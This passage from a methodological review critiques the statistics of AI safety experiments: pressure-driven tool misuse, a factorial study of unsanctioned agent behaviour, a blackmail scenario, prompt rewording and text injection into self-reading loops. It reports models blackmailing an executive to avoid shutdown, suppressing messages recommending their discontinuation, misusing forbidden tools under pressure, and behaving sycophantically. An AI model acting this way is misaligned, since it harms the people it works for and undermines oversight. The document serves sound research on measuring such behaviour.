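GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly the same misuse rate without pressure, but the evidence that the pressure messages affected them is much stronger for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If GPT-4o had kept its no-pressure rate of 3.9% at all 13 stages, up to 40% of its runs would have ended in misuse, close to the actual 46%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives at most 38%, about half of its actual 78%, so extra chances alone can't explain its result.

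Because Gemini 2.5 Pro's cumulative rate climbs steeply, Sehwag and colleagues describe its safety as breaking down at low levels of pressure. But its step rate was no higher after the first message than before any message. Much of the climb may come from giving a model with a high baseline rate several more chances to break the rules.

Most step rates in the table fall at higher levels, but rates can fall this way even if strong pressure doesn't make agents safer. In an invented example, a model has a 40% chance of misuse at every level on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. The step rate is 20% at the first level, 15% at the second and about 1% at the eighth, because by then nearly all the remaining runs are on tasks where misuse never happens.

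A rising step rate is therefore more informative than a falling one. If the chance of misuse on each task stayed constant from level to level, the average step rate could only stay the same or fall. GPT-4o's rose from 2.0% at level 2 to 5.9% at level 6. Between levels 10 and 11, the rate rose from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4o, from 1.0% to 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.5% to 1.7% for o3-mini. Repeated chances can't explain a jump at the same level in several models, so something in the level-11 messages, perhaps a more senior sender, probably had an effect.

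Sehwag and colleagues also report that misuse often immediately followed a pressure message, as it did in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B. They interpret this as a rapid collapse of safety reasoning. However, an agent that has given up can act again only when the next message arrives, so any later misuse is likely to come right after a message, whatever the message contains.

### Assigning each run to a single level

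In a simple design, researchers would randomly assign each run to one pressure level, with one message and the same number of turns. Differences between levels would then be due to the messages, not to the number of chances the agent had to break a rule. One group should receive a neutral message, such as a request for a status update, because any new message might prompt the agent to try something else. Another group could receive the mildest pressure message twelve times. Comparing this group with the escalating series would show how much repetition affects behaviour without any rise in intensity.

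This wouldn't take more runs than the original experiment. Combining the 979 tasks with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 cases, or about 450 for each of 13 levels. Distinguishing a misuse rate of 5% from 10% takes about 430 independent runs per level, by the formula in the section on repeated runs. The cases aren't fully independent, since each task appears six times, but the experimenter can ensure that no task appears twice at the same level.

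The escalating design is still useful in practice because it shows whether an agent will eventually give in if people keep pushing. It includes a condition with no pressure and covers nearly a thousand tasks, so the evidence isn't anecdotal. But the criticism about control conditions applies, because without neutral messages for comparison, nobody can tell whether the agent is responding to pressure or only to repeated messages.

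### An informal test with five levels

A small, informal experiment from 2026 gave each run one of five levels of pressure to answer, ranging from none to a threat of shutdown. It asked eight models about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, and measured how often they declined to make up an answer. It therefore tested fabrication rather than the use of a forbidden tool. With about 640 answers at each level, the models declined in 87.6%, 90.7%, 64.7%, 53.7% and 51.5% of cases, in order from no pressure to the shutdown threat.

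By far the largest drop, 26 points, came at the third level, the first to forbid models from admitting that they didn't know. The experiment's conclusion is that this one kind of instruction causes a sudden change in behaviour, while the amount of pressure matters little. That is plausible, but the levels have no natural spacing, so an intermediate level between the second and third might have split the drop into two smaller ones. The average also hides large differences between models. From the first level to the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100%, while Mistral Large fell from 97.8% to 35.6%.

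A second set of questions, on invented drugs, court cases and hardware, produced a drop of 21.5 points in the same place, which supports the idea of a switch. In this set, the threat of shutdown lowered the rate further, from 70.5% to 44.8%, although it had made almost no difference in the first set. Because this part of the experiment had only about 45 answers per level and its two scoring methods agreed barely more often than by chance, it is still unclear whether threats have any additional effect.

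### Twelve circumstances varied independently

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied circumstances that they could switch on and off separately. They built 11 environments that give an AI system an opportunity for what they call unsanctioned behaviour. For example, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI, and a spam filter can hide a security alert. A language model judged whether the specific behaviour had occurred. The study covers 23 models and 628,653 runs. The researchers registered their questions and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

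They call six of the twelve factors strategic, because these affect whether breaking a rule would serve the AI's goals:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicts with what the people around it want
- whether it is under threat of replacement or restriction
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose
- whether its written reasoning is private

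The other six are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label that marks the model's reasoning.

Each factor has between two and eight possible values, which gives about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers drew the value of each factor at random for every run, independently of the others. One run therefore provides information on all twelve factors at once. To estimate the effects, they used a logistic model:

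ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + c1(F1) + c2(F2) + … + c12(F12).

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, F1 to F12 are the values of the factors, and c1 to c12 are the amounts those values add to the logit. The intercept b differs between pairings of model and environment because some pairings have much higher rates than others.

The statistical model is Bayesian: it starts with a range of plausible values for every coefficient, called the prior, and updates this range on the data. The prior for b is centred on −3, which corresponds to a rate of about 5%. The prior for each effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a 95% probability that a given value multiplies the odds by between 1/7 and 7. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but the estimates mostly reflect it when there is little, which is why the researchers left six models out of one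 of their main comparisons.

### What an odds ratio means

If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and a change in circumstances multiplies them by e^c. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by (0.05/0.95) / (0.01/0.99) = 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also four percentage points, multiplies them by only 1.17. Doubling the odds roughly doubles the rate of a rare behaviour, from 1% to about 2%, but it raises a rate of 33% only to 50% and a rate of 96% only to 98%.

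Odds ratios can rank effects differently from percentage points. In *PropensityBench*, the rate rose by 8.0 points for o4-mini and by 17.4 points for Qwen 3 8B between no pressure and level 12, but both rises correspond to an odds ratio of 2.2. (Both ratios include the effect of extra chances.)

Järviniemi and colleagues consider odds ratios more informative than differences in rates, and they are right when it comes to comparing circumstances across models with very different baselines. Predicting how many incidents to expect still requires the percentages, because four extra incidents per hundred runs do the same damage whether the rate started at 1% or at 50%.

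### Which circumstances mattered

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the AI a goal, making its goal conflict with people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or consult someone. Of the clear effects that a goal or goal conflict had on a model in an environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the label for the reasoning made almost no difference.

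Whether the unsanctioned action would work also mattered little. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent elements of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that they often described goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the information on whether an action would work was easier to miss. The result could therefore partly reflect a smaller dose of that information.

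The researchers compared the six strategic factors with the other six by measuring how much each group improved the model's predictions of behaviour. They used the average marginal contribution, described in the section on tools, but applied it to the two groups of factors rather than to single tools.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement on average, and for between 30% and 70% for most models. This nearly even split depends partly on the researchers' choices. A factor explains little if it rarely changes, and the three instructions against unwanted behaviour together appeared in only 15% of runs. Using them more often could have raised the share of the non-strategic factors. The researchers say it is unclear what to infer from the figure, beyond the fact that strategic circumstances affect behaviour.

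### The trend with capability

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in the overall weight of strategic factors. Among individual factors, the most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to goal conflict. This was especially pronounced in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Much of that trend comes from one environment, in which a busy manager tells an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the manager to confirm first, which may be reasonable when so much money is at stake. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much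 smaller in the two most capable groups.

The newest models also provide little data. Opus 4.5 behaved in unsanctioned ways in only two of the 11 environments, and 344 of its 532 cases come from the purchasing email. All 678 of GPT-5's cases come from an environment where the AI fails to flag an incorrect automated decision. Looking for a trend across models therefore partly means comparing different behaviours in different settings.

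In 30% of the runs the researchers checked, Opus 4.5 also wrote that it was or might be in a test. The figure was 69% in the other environment where it misbehaved. Its behaviour in these environments may therefore be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use.

### Unordered factors and missing interactions

This experiment shows which circumstances matter, but it yields few dose-response curves. Goal conflict is only present or absent, so the experiment can't measure how its effect changes with intensity. The eight dates have an order, but a later date isn't a larger dose, and the eight labels have no order. Instructions about independence come closest to a dose, with five values ranging from requiring the agent to consult people to strongly encouraging it to act alone. The statistical model estimates the effect of each value separately, as Kutomanov did with bins, so it could detect a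 reversal in the middle of that range.

To compare the capability groups, the researchers summed the absolute values of each factor's coefficients, which favours factors with many values. In a hypothetical example, one factor has two values, with coefficients of +0.35 and −0.35, and another has eight, four with coefficients of +0.1 and four with −0.1. Changing the first factor can double the odds, while changing the second can raise them by at most 22%, but the second has the larger sum (0.8 compared with 0.7). Järviniemi and colleagues point out this bias and advise against using the sums to compare individual factors.

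The logistic model also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it faces both a threat and a goal conflict, but in 2% when it faces only one or neither (invented figures). With equal numbers of runs in all four conditions, the fitted logistic model would have each factor multiplying the odds by about six, even though neither has any effect alone. Adding a term for the combination, called an interaction, would fix this.

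The researchers tested only a few interactions, all involving whether the action would work, and found nothing significant. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to estimate, which is often true. In selected pairings of AI model and environment, they ran each configuration 30 times to separate chance from the variation that a perfect statistical model could predict. Even with factors specific to each environment added to the original twelve, the logistic model explained only about half of this predictable variation on average. Interactions may account for some of the rest, although in one case the likely cause was the choice of documents shown to the AI.

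### Tuning an environment until it produces misbehaviour

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers changed the environments until the models did. This is common in research on rare behaviour, but it creates a problem called circular analysis.

Suppose an experimenter writes a scenario in which a company plans to replace an AI, and tries 20 versions of the text. Because of some accident of wording, the AI misbehaves in 40% of runs with one version and never with the other 19. The experimenter keeps that version, deletes the threat of replacement and finds that the misbehaviour disappears. If almost any edit would have undone the accident, deleting a paragraph about the weather might have had the same effect. The average rate across the 20 versions is only 2%, so we should expect a drop after a change even if the AI was not acting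 to preserve itself.

Chance makes the problem worse. If the true rate is 5% for all 20 versions and the experimenter runs each one ten times, the highest observed rate will most likely be 20%. Fresh runs of the chosen version remove this error, because they would show a rate of about 5%. They don't correct for an accident of wording, which affects every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced both risks by testing each modification on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept changes that raised the average rate across combinations, so the tuning didn't favour one condition as strongly as it would have in the example. Some bias may remain, because conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour appeared more often and so had more influence on the tuning. A goal conflict, for instance, was present in 75% of runs. Tuning on some environments and measuring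 on others would be a stricter protection, but good environments were already the study's scarcest resource.

These precautions, the registered plan and the independently varied factors address most of the criticism about missing hypotheses and controls. But they can't show how often such behaviour occurs in normal use, because the environments were still designed to produce it.

### Rewording prompts as a control

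Circular analysis suggests a useful control for any experiment on prompts. Besides removing the threat, the experimenter can separately reword the scenario without changing its meaning. If both edits reduce misbehaviour equally, the threat wasn't the cause. Rewording also reveals effects that rerunning the same prompt does not. In Riasat's gene tables, for example, each prompt gave stable answers, but a slight change in emphasis gave a different list.

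Järviniemi and colleagues found that rephrasing the user's instructions in their environments had practically no effect, while changing details relevant to the task, such as the stated threshold for reporting a problem, had large effects. This is reassuring, but it applies only to the environments and rephrasings they tested.

A short project from 2026 tested rewording more broadly. It applied 26 kinds of variation, from typos and formatting to tone and hypothetical framing, to three tests, one each for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and ran them on 14 models. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed the scores of almost all models by more than repeating the original prompt did. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but less clearly. Hypothetical framing consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. Otherwise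 the results varied between models and tests, and deeper changes in wording didn't reliably have larger effects than typos.

These data are too sparse to show much about any single variation. The project used only two or three base prompts per test, with 20 runs of each original prompt and four of each variation. If a model lies half the time, its average over four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would look significant by chance. Comparing the sizes of two changes is fair only if both are averaged over the same number of runs, because averages over fewer runs vary more by chance. The project supports using rewording as a control, but an experimenter still has to measure how much rewording changes behaviour in each new test.

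A case study with Prism, a tool in which AI agents plan and run experiments on safety tests, used a similar control on a blackmail scenario published by Lynch and colleagues in 2025. In the scenario, an AI learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. GPT-4.1 uses blackmail in about 70% of runs. The tool first removed prompts that encourage the AI to act independently, which hardly changed the blackmail rate. But in a small sample, direct threats fell from 80% to 56%, and GPT-4.1 more often used veiled or indirect pressure.

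Prism then planned a test with 40 runs in each of three conditions: the original prompt, a prompt without the encouragement, and a prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length in its place, as a placebo. Forty runs per condition is slightly too few for a shift of this size, because a drop from 80% has to be about 28 percentage points to be detected four times out of five.

According to the case study, small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail more indirectly, for instance by having a trusted ally make the threat. The scenario's built-in scoring missed these cases because it counted blackmail only if the AI mentioned the affair directly in an email to the executive. An experimenter who relied on that score could see the measured rate fall and wrongly conclude that the prompt change had made the model safer, when the blackmail had only taken a form the score didn't count.

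## Injected text in a model that reads its own output

Agents in the pressure experiments received repeated messages, so any of those messages could have caused what happened later. Injecting one piece of text and then leaving the system alone is a cleaner test of whether a disturbance has a lasting effect. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with GPT-4o mini in a loop where the model keeps reading its own output. The dose is the number of tokens injected.

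### The loop and its end states

Each run starts from a short seed text, which the model has to continue. At every step it writes up to 120 tokens (about 600 characters), and the harness adds them to the text the model reads next. If X_t is the text at step t and Y_t is what the model writes, then

X_(t+1) = clip(X_t + Y_t),

where + joins the two texts and clip keeps only the last 12,000 characters. A run lasts 30 steps. The temperature is 0.8, so two runs from the same seed soon differ.

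At step 15, the injected text replaces the model's output. It is a late passage from another run of the same loop, adjusted to the required length, so it resembles something the model might have written. Kaplanski calls this text adversarial, but it contains no hostile instructions. The main experiment had eight doses from 20 to 400 tokens, plus a zero dose. Each had 200 runs, four from each of 50 seeds, with ten seeds of each kind (philosophical, practical, creative, reflective and emotional).

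To compare how the runs ended, Kaplanski fed the last 4,000 characters of each text to an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorted the texts into 12 clusters. Another language model examined the clusters and identified style as the main difference between them, with styles such as sentimental stories, policy discussions and tutorials.

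### Three ways to count a change

The simplest endpoint, raw switching, counts a run if it ends in a different cluster from a control run with the same seed and no injection. Two control runs can also end in different clusters, so net switching subtracts the rate at which that happens, called the stochastic floor. Neither endpoint shows whether the injection moved the run immediately. A third endpoint, lasting escape, therefore requires the run to change cluster right after the injection and still be outside its original cluster at the end. A stricter version requires it to stay in the same new cluster.

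Suppose a run is in cluster 3 before the injection. If it jumps to cluster 7 and returns to 3, the effect was temporary. If it jumps to 7 and ends in 9, it meets the looser definition of lasting escape but not the stricter one. If it stays in 3 at first and drifts to 5 ten steps later, it meets neither definition, though it may still count as a raw switch.

| Tokens injected | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Jumped and stayed in the new cluster |
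|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | +6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | +16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | +22.8 | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | +28.3 | 9.0% |
| 160 | 60.5% | +25.8 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | +27.3 | 13.0% |
| 300 | 65.5% | +30.8 | 14.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | +32.3 | 16.0% |

The floor is 34.7%, far above the 5 to 15% disagreement between identical agent runs in most of the earlier studies. Kaplanski reports an interval of 31.0 to 38.6%, based on 600 pairs of control runs. However, four runs on each of 50 seeds form only 300 different pairs. The analysis counts each pair twice, so the true interval is wider.

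The right endpoint to measure depends on the harm. Someone worried that a web page could take over an agent for the rest of a task needs to measure lasting escape. But if the agent can delete a database in one step, even a passing effect is dangerous. Kaplanski points out that many tests of such attacks measure only whether the model follows the injected instruction right away.

### An ED50 near 40 tokens

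The raw switching rate passes 50% at about 40 tokens. A Hill-type curve gives an ED50 of 36 tokens, a logistic model that allows for differences between groups gives 41, and resampling the five kinds of seed gives a median estimate of 52.

The two meanings of ED50 happen to give almost the same dose here, because the curve rises from a floor of about 35% to a plateau of about 67%, which puts half of the maximum effect at a response of about 51%. With a floor of 10% and the same plateau, half of the maximum effect would be at a response of 38.5%. If identical runs disagreed 50% of the time without any injection, the dose for a 50% response would be zero, even though that dose has no effect.

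The estimate is also less precise than it appears from the three similar figures. Resampling gives a wide 95% interval, 8.5 to 242 tokens, because there are only five kinds of seed. Under Kaplanski's rule, the threshold counts as located only if this interval lies within the range of tested doses. The lowest dose was 20 tokens, so the result doesn't meet the rule, although the paper counts it as a pass.

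The net effect at 400 tokens is 32 points, which doesn't mean that the injection redirected 32% of runs. Some redirected runs would have differed from their controls anyway. If the injection redirects a share q of runs, all of which then differ from their controls, and the rest differ at the floor rate f, raw switching is q + (1 − q)f. Solving for q gives

q = (0.670 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) = 0.49,

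or about half of the runs. Toxicologists use the same correction for insects that would have died without the poison. Kaplanski requires a net effect of 50 points for a "net ED50", which would take a raw rate of 85%.

The plateau at 67% could mean that the injection erased nearly all influence of the seed, rather than, as Kaplanski suggests, that a third of the runs resisted it. If half of all runs end in one large cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the other 11, two unrelated runs will differ only 73% of the time, which is close to the plateau.

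Kaplanski also ran parts of the experiment in an earlier pilot and a later test, each with 50 runs per dose. The curve rose both times, but its level changed. The pilot gave 34% at 80 tokens and 54% at 200, the later test gave 54% and 70%, and the main experiment gave 57.5% and 62%. The pilot alone put the ED50 near 150 tokens. One likely reason for the different levels is that the clusters, and therefore the floor, differed between experiments. In the pilot, injecting off-topic paragraphs gave only 22 to 26% at doses from 20 to 400 tokens, so its floor was probably well below 35%. A floor from one experiment can't safely be subtracted from the results of another.

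### What the model remembers

In the main experiment, the stricter kind of lasting escape reaches only 16% at 400 tokens, and Kaplanski reports 36% for the looser kind. With full history, where the model can read everything since the start of the run, the looser kind passes 50% near 400 tokens. The table gives results for this version of the loop, with 200 runs per dose up to 400 tokens and 100 runs per dose above that.

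| Tokens injected | Jumped at once | Jumped and stayed in the new cluster | Jumped and ended outside the original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 18% | 31% |
| 400 | 68% | 29% | 53% |
| 600 | 85% | 37% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 41% | 69% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 51% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 32% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 41% | 78% |

Kaplanski attributes the difference to forgetting. With the 12,000-character limit, the injected text drops out of memory after 10 to 15 steps, and the model goes back to its earlier style. The paper's own figures don't fit this explanation well, though it would be an important finding for agents with limited memory if it were correct.

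A 400-token injection is about 1,600 characters, and the model writes about 8,400 more in the 14 steps that follow. The last 12,000 characters at the end of the run therefore still include the whole injection and about 2,000 characters from before it. The limit removes most of the original text, which might be expected to make a return to the old style less likely.

The difference between the two versions also appears before the limit could have caused it. The text was only about 10,000 characters long at the time of the injection, so the limit hadn't removed anything yet. Even so, 69 of 200 runs (34.5%) with the limit jumped immediately after a 400-token injection, while 68% did with full history. Of the 69 runs that jumped, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 24 ended in another one and 13 returned. So 56 of the 69 (81%) ended outside their original cluster, almost the same share as with full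 history (53 of 68, or 78%).

The gap may therefore be partly due to differences in clusters rather than memory. More than one set of clusters also seems to have been used, because 36% of runs can't have jumped and stayed away if only 34.5% jumped at all. The 69 runs imply a rate of 28%. If the 36% comes from clusters shared with the full-history runs, differences in memory would still have to account for a gap of 17 points. Sorting both sets of runs into the same clusters would settle this. Testing the limited version above 400 tokens would also help, since the full-history curve reaches 50% only at about that dose.

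Memory has a much clearer effect when each output replaces all earlier text. In one such loop the model paraphrases its last output, and in another it summarises and then negates it. Injections of 80 or 200 tokens changed the final cluster in 90 to 98% of runs. The injected text becomes the model's entire memory, so injecting it is the same as restarting the run from a different seed. In a variant where the model could see the injected text for one step but the harness kept only the model's own output, the rate fell to between 12% and 32%.

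That last range could be mostly noise. The listed rate for controls is 0%, but the same rate is listed for controls in the original loop, where identical runs disagree about a third of the time. These tests apparently compared each control run with itself, which can't measure how much identical runs differ by chance.

### A dip at high doses

With full history, the share of runs that jumped and stayed in the new cluster falls from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rises to 41% at 3,000. The size of the dip, measured against the average of the two neighbouring doses, is

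(51 + 41)/2 − 32 = 14 points.

The looser kind of escape shows no such dip beyond what chance would produce. Kaplanski ran four checks to find out what caused it.

At these doses, the injected text combined passages from several runs, which might have pulled the model in different directions. To test this, Kaplanski repeated a single passage until it reached the required length. With 50 new runs per dose, the rates were 44%, 32% and 40%, so mixing passages doesn't seem to cause the dip. But the dip in these runs is 10 points with a standard error of about 8, which is weak evidence that there is a dip at all. Unexpectedly, only 54 to 58% of runs ended outside their original cluster, compared with 74 to 79% for mixed passages. The model may recover more easily from repeated text.

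The second check varied the measurement. The dip was largest with the usual 12 clusters, close to zero with 3 and only 4 points with 32. Recording the new cluster at step 18 instead of step 15 reduced the dip from 14 to 6.5 points. The smaller dip at step 18 makes sense because 1,500 injected tokens are about 6,000 characters and the embedding covers only the last 4,000, so a "new cluster" recorded right after the injection describes only the injected text.

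The third check tested whether runs scattered over more clusters after a dose of 2,000 tokens than after the neighbouring doses. Scatter was measured by entropy, which is higher when a run's final cluster is harder to predict from the one it first jumped to. Entropy at that dose was 0.18 bits above the average for the neighbouring doses, less than the 0.25-bit difference Kaplanski had set as the threshold.

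Finally, Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps and sorted them into the same clusters as before. The dip shrank from 14.3 points to 3.9. The rate at 2,000 tokens rose from 31% to 46%, while the rates at the other two doses rose by only 2 and 6 points. (The paper's text describes the opposite, with the other doses moving towards the middle one.)

Kaplanski concludes that the dip depends on the endpoint and on when the run ends, and isn't a lasting feature of the loop. The second check supports this best. The fourth is weaker because the interval for the remaining dip runs from a 15.8-point drop to a 6.8-point rise, so it doesn't rule out a dip as large as the original. Kaplanski designed these checks after seeing the dip, and describes them as rules for a future replication rather than as confirmation.

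The study has one author, and the dose-response results come from one small model released in 2024. In a smaller set of tests on GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, text from other runs again had more effect than random words (38% compared with 18%), but these tests didn't repeat the dose-response curve. An algorithm chooses the clusters, and the results depend on how it does so. At 400 tokens with limited memory, the rate of jumping to a new cluster and staying there is 10% with 4 clusters, 16% with 12 and 39.5% with an algorithm that picks the number itself. The study's main value is its method, particularly the separate endpoints and the measured floor.

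### Sensitive dependence

In this loop, a difference of one token at an early step can change everything the model writes later. Mathematicians speak of sensitive dependence on initial conditions when small differences grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt).

Here d(0) is the initial difference between two runs, d(t) is the difference after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The difference doubles every ln(2)/λ steps if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

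A standard example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which feeds each result back in as the next input. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.088 and 0.069 after five steps, and to 0.043 and 0.620 after ten. The difference doubles at each step on average (λ = 0.69) until the range of possible values limits it.

Measuring λ is harder in language models because text changes in whole tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) made tiny changes to a model's internal numbers while it reasoned. The internal states of the original and altered runs moved closer together while their tokens matched, then separated abruptly once a single token differed. The estimated exponent was therefore negative at first and positive later, and the paper concludes that the jumps rule out a reliable overall value. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes similarly uneven effects from rounding errors, which change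 nothing for some inputs and dominate the output for others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists one kind of Lyapunov exponent as still unmeasured in language models.

### Divergence in groups of agents

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured how fast runs of a whole group of agents drift apart. In each run, a committee of five agents discusses a policy question for 20 rounds and chooses among three options. Every round, each agent states how strongly it prefers each option. The researchers averaged these preferences within each committee, calculated the average distance D(t) between all pairs of runs, and estimated the rate of divergence λ as the slope of ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20.

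One experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on software that always gave the same output for the same input, and changed only the wording or formatting of the question, in 20 versions with the same meaning. The committees of agents still diverged, and on some questions the final recommendation often changed. Agents that each answered once without discussion were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to amplify differences.

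This is good evidence that deterministic software doesn't make a committee's decisions robust. It is weaker evidence of sensitive dependence in the strict sense, which is about the effect of a single small difference at the start. Here the agents receive the reworded question again in every round, so the change keeps influencing them.

In another experiment, Shimao and colleagues repeated identical runs on hosted models at temperature zero. For one health question, λ was 0.022 when all agents used the same model and had no roles. It was 0.054 with roles alone, 0.095 with different models alone, and 0.052 with both. The distance doubles about every seven rounds at λ = 0.095 and about every 31 rounds at λ = 0.022, which is longer than the discussion lasts.

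A positive λ doesn't prove exponential growth. If each run picked up new random changes in every round and nothing amplified them, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a line to the logarithm of that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives λ = 0.051, about the same as the values for both kinds of committee with roles. Only the value of 0.095 is clearly higher. Shimao and colleagues call λ a practical index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos.

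When agents could read only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, λ fell in all four scenarios tested. This fits the idea that old differences keep growing because agents keep responding to them.

Interaction can dampen small differences as well as amplify them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that small fluctuations in conversation can make large simulations impossible to replicate. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested four families of models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simulated social network. Interaction amplified some changes and dampened others, depending on the model and the change. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), language models drove 22 simulated cars on a road. Starting one car at 7.0 instead of 8.33 metres per second had no measurable effect after a few seconds,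 but this result comes from a single pair of runs.

Runs can also diverge in wording while staying close in meaning. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings stayed close to where they had started, and separate runs remained similar to each other. Injecting unrelated text every 30 rounds did not reliably widen the range of meanings. These systems would therefore seem unstable if an experimenter compared words, but very stable if they compared embeddings.

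### Why unpredictable runs can have a smooth average

Sensitive dependence describes how two runs separate over time. In a chaotic dose-response curve, neighbouring doses give different average responses, and the differences reappear when the experiment is repeated. Sensitive dependence doesn't imply a chaotic dose-response curve, because randomness can average out the differences between runs.

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) shows both possibilities. Suppose the dose is the starting value and the response is whether x is above 0.5 after 20 steps. If the starting values are exact, the response switches back and forth as the dose changes by tiny amounts, and repeating the experiment gives the same pattern. If each starting value has a random error of a few hundredths, about half of the runs end above 0.5 at every dose, and the curve is flat.

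In a language model, the random error comes from sampling. Kaplanski's identical runs ended in different clusters a third of the time, yet the raw switching rate rose fairly smoothly with the dose. Its only fall, from 63.0% to 60.5%, is well within noise. Feedback can make the average response uneven only where there is too little randomness to smooth out differences between neighbouring doses, as on deterministic software at temperature zero.

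Thresholds have a stronger effect when all runs share them, as with the token limit that stopped most of the longest chains of tool calls. With a different limit for each run, success would have declined gradually.

A memory limit can also create a shared threshold. Suppose an agent can hold 12,000 characters and has already read 10,000, starting with an important rule. A tool result of 1,900 characters leaves the rule intact, but one of 2,100 starts to cut it off. The agent's behaviour could then change abruptly between two nearly equal doses. Steering a model's activations can also produce abrupt changes, as the next section shows.

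An average can also combine tasks that respond differently. The table gives raw switching for each kind of seed in Kaplanski's pilot, with ten runs per cell.

| Kind of seed | 20 tokens | 80 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 10% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Practical | 40% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Creative | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Reflective | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
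| Emotional | 30% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 26% | 34% | 54% | 48% |

Kaplanski interprets these as five different curves rather than five noisy versions of one, but the evidence for this is weak. The curves look different, but each cell has a standard error of about 15 points. A chi-square test that compares the five kinds at each dose and sums the results gives 25.0 on 16 degrees of freedom (p = 0.07), and the evidence is weaker still because some runs share a seed. Determining whether the curves differ would require more kinds of seed, with more runs of each.

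If the differences are real, how smoothly the average rises depends on the number of kinds. When many kinds each switch at a different dose, the average rises gradually, as with the tasks in the first section. With only five equally common kinds, it rises in five steps of 20 points. Changing the mix of tasks from one dose to the next can also create bumps.

### Testing for a chaotic curve

If an experimenter tests ten neighbouring doses with 40 independent runs each, and the true response rate is 50% at every dose, the observed rates will still scatter with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. A plot of these rates can easily show a peak of 62% next to a trough of 40%.

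A chi-square test compares the observed scatter with this noise:

χ² = Σ 40 × (p_j − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p_j is the rate at dose j and p̄ is the average over all ten doses. If only noise is present, χ² averages 9, the number of degrees of freedom (one less than the number of doses), and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. A scatter of 16 points gives

χ² = 9 × 0.16² / 0.00625 = 36.9,

which noise alone would produce about three times in 100,000 experiments. The cutoff of 16.9 corresponds to a scatter of about 11 points, so anything below that is compatible with a flat curve.

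If the response rises or falls over the range, the experimenter should first fit a smooth curve, such as the logistic one from the section on instructions, and test the scatter around it. When the same tasks appear at every dose, the runs aren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. The experimenter can instead shuffle the dose labels within each task many times and count how often the shuffled data scatter at least as much as the real data.

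A large χ² shows that something besides independent noise varied between the doses, but not that the dose was responsible. Only a repeat on fresh runs can show whether the dose caused the pattern, and it needs new sampling seeds, shuffled doses and irrelevant variations of the prompt, as described in the section on repeated runs.

If the pattern depends on the dose, doses with high rates in the first batch should tend to have high rates in the second. In the example, the rates have a standard deviation of 16 points, and noise alone would give about 7.9. Because variances add, the true responses have a standard deviation of √(16² − 7.9²), or 13.9 points. The correlation between the two sets of ten rates should then be about 13.9² / 16² = 0.75. If the bumps were specific to the first batch, it should be near zero. With only ten doses, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant,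 and a real pattern of this size would produce one that high about three times in four. More runs per dose would make the test more reliable.

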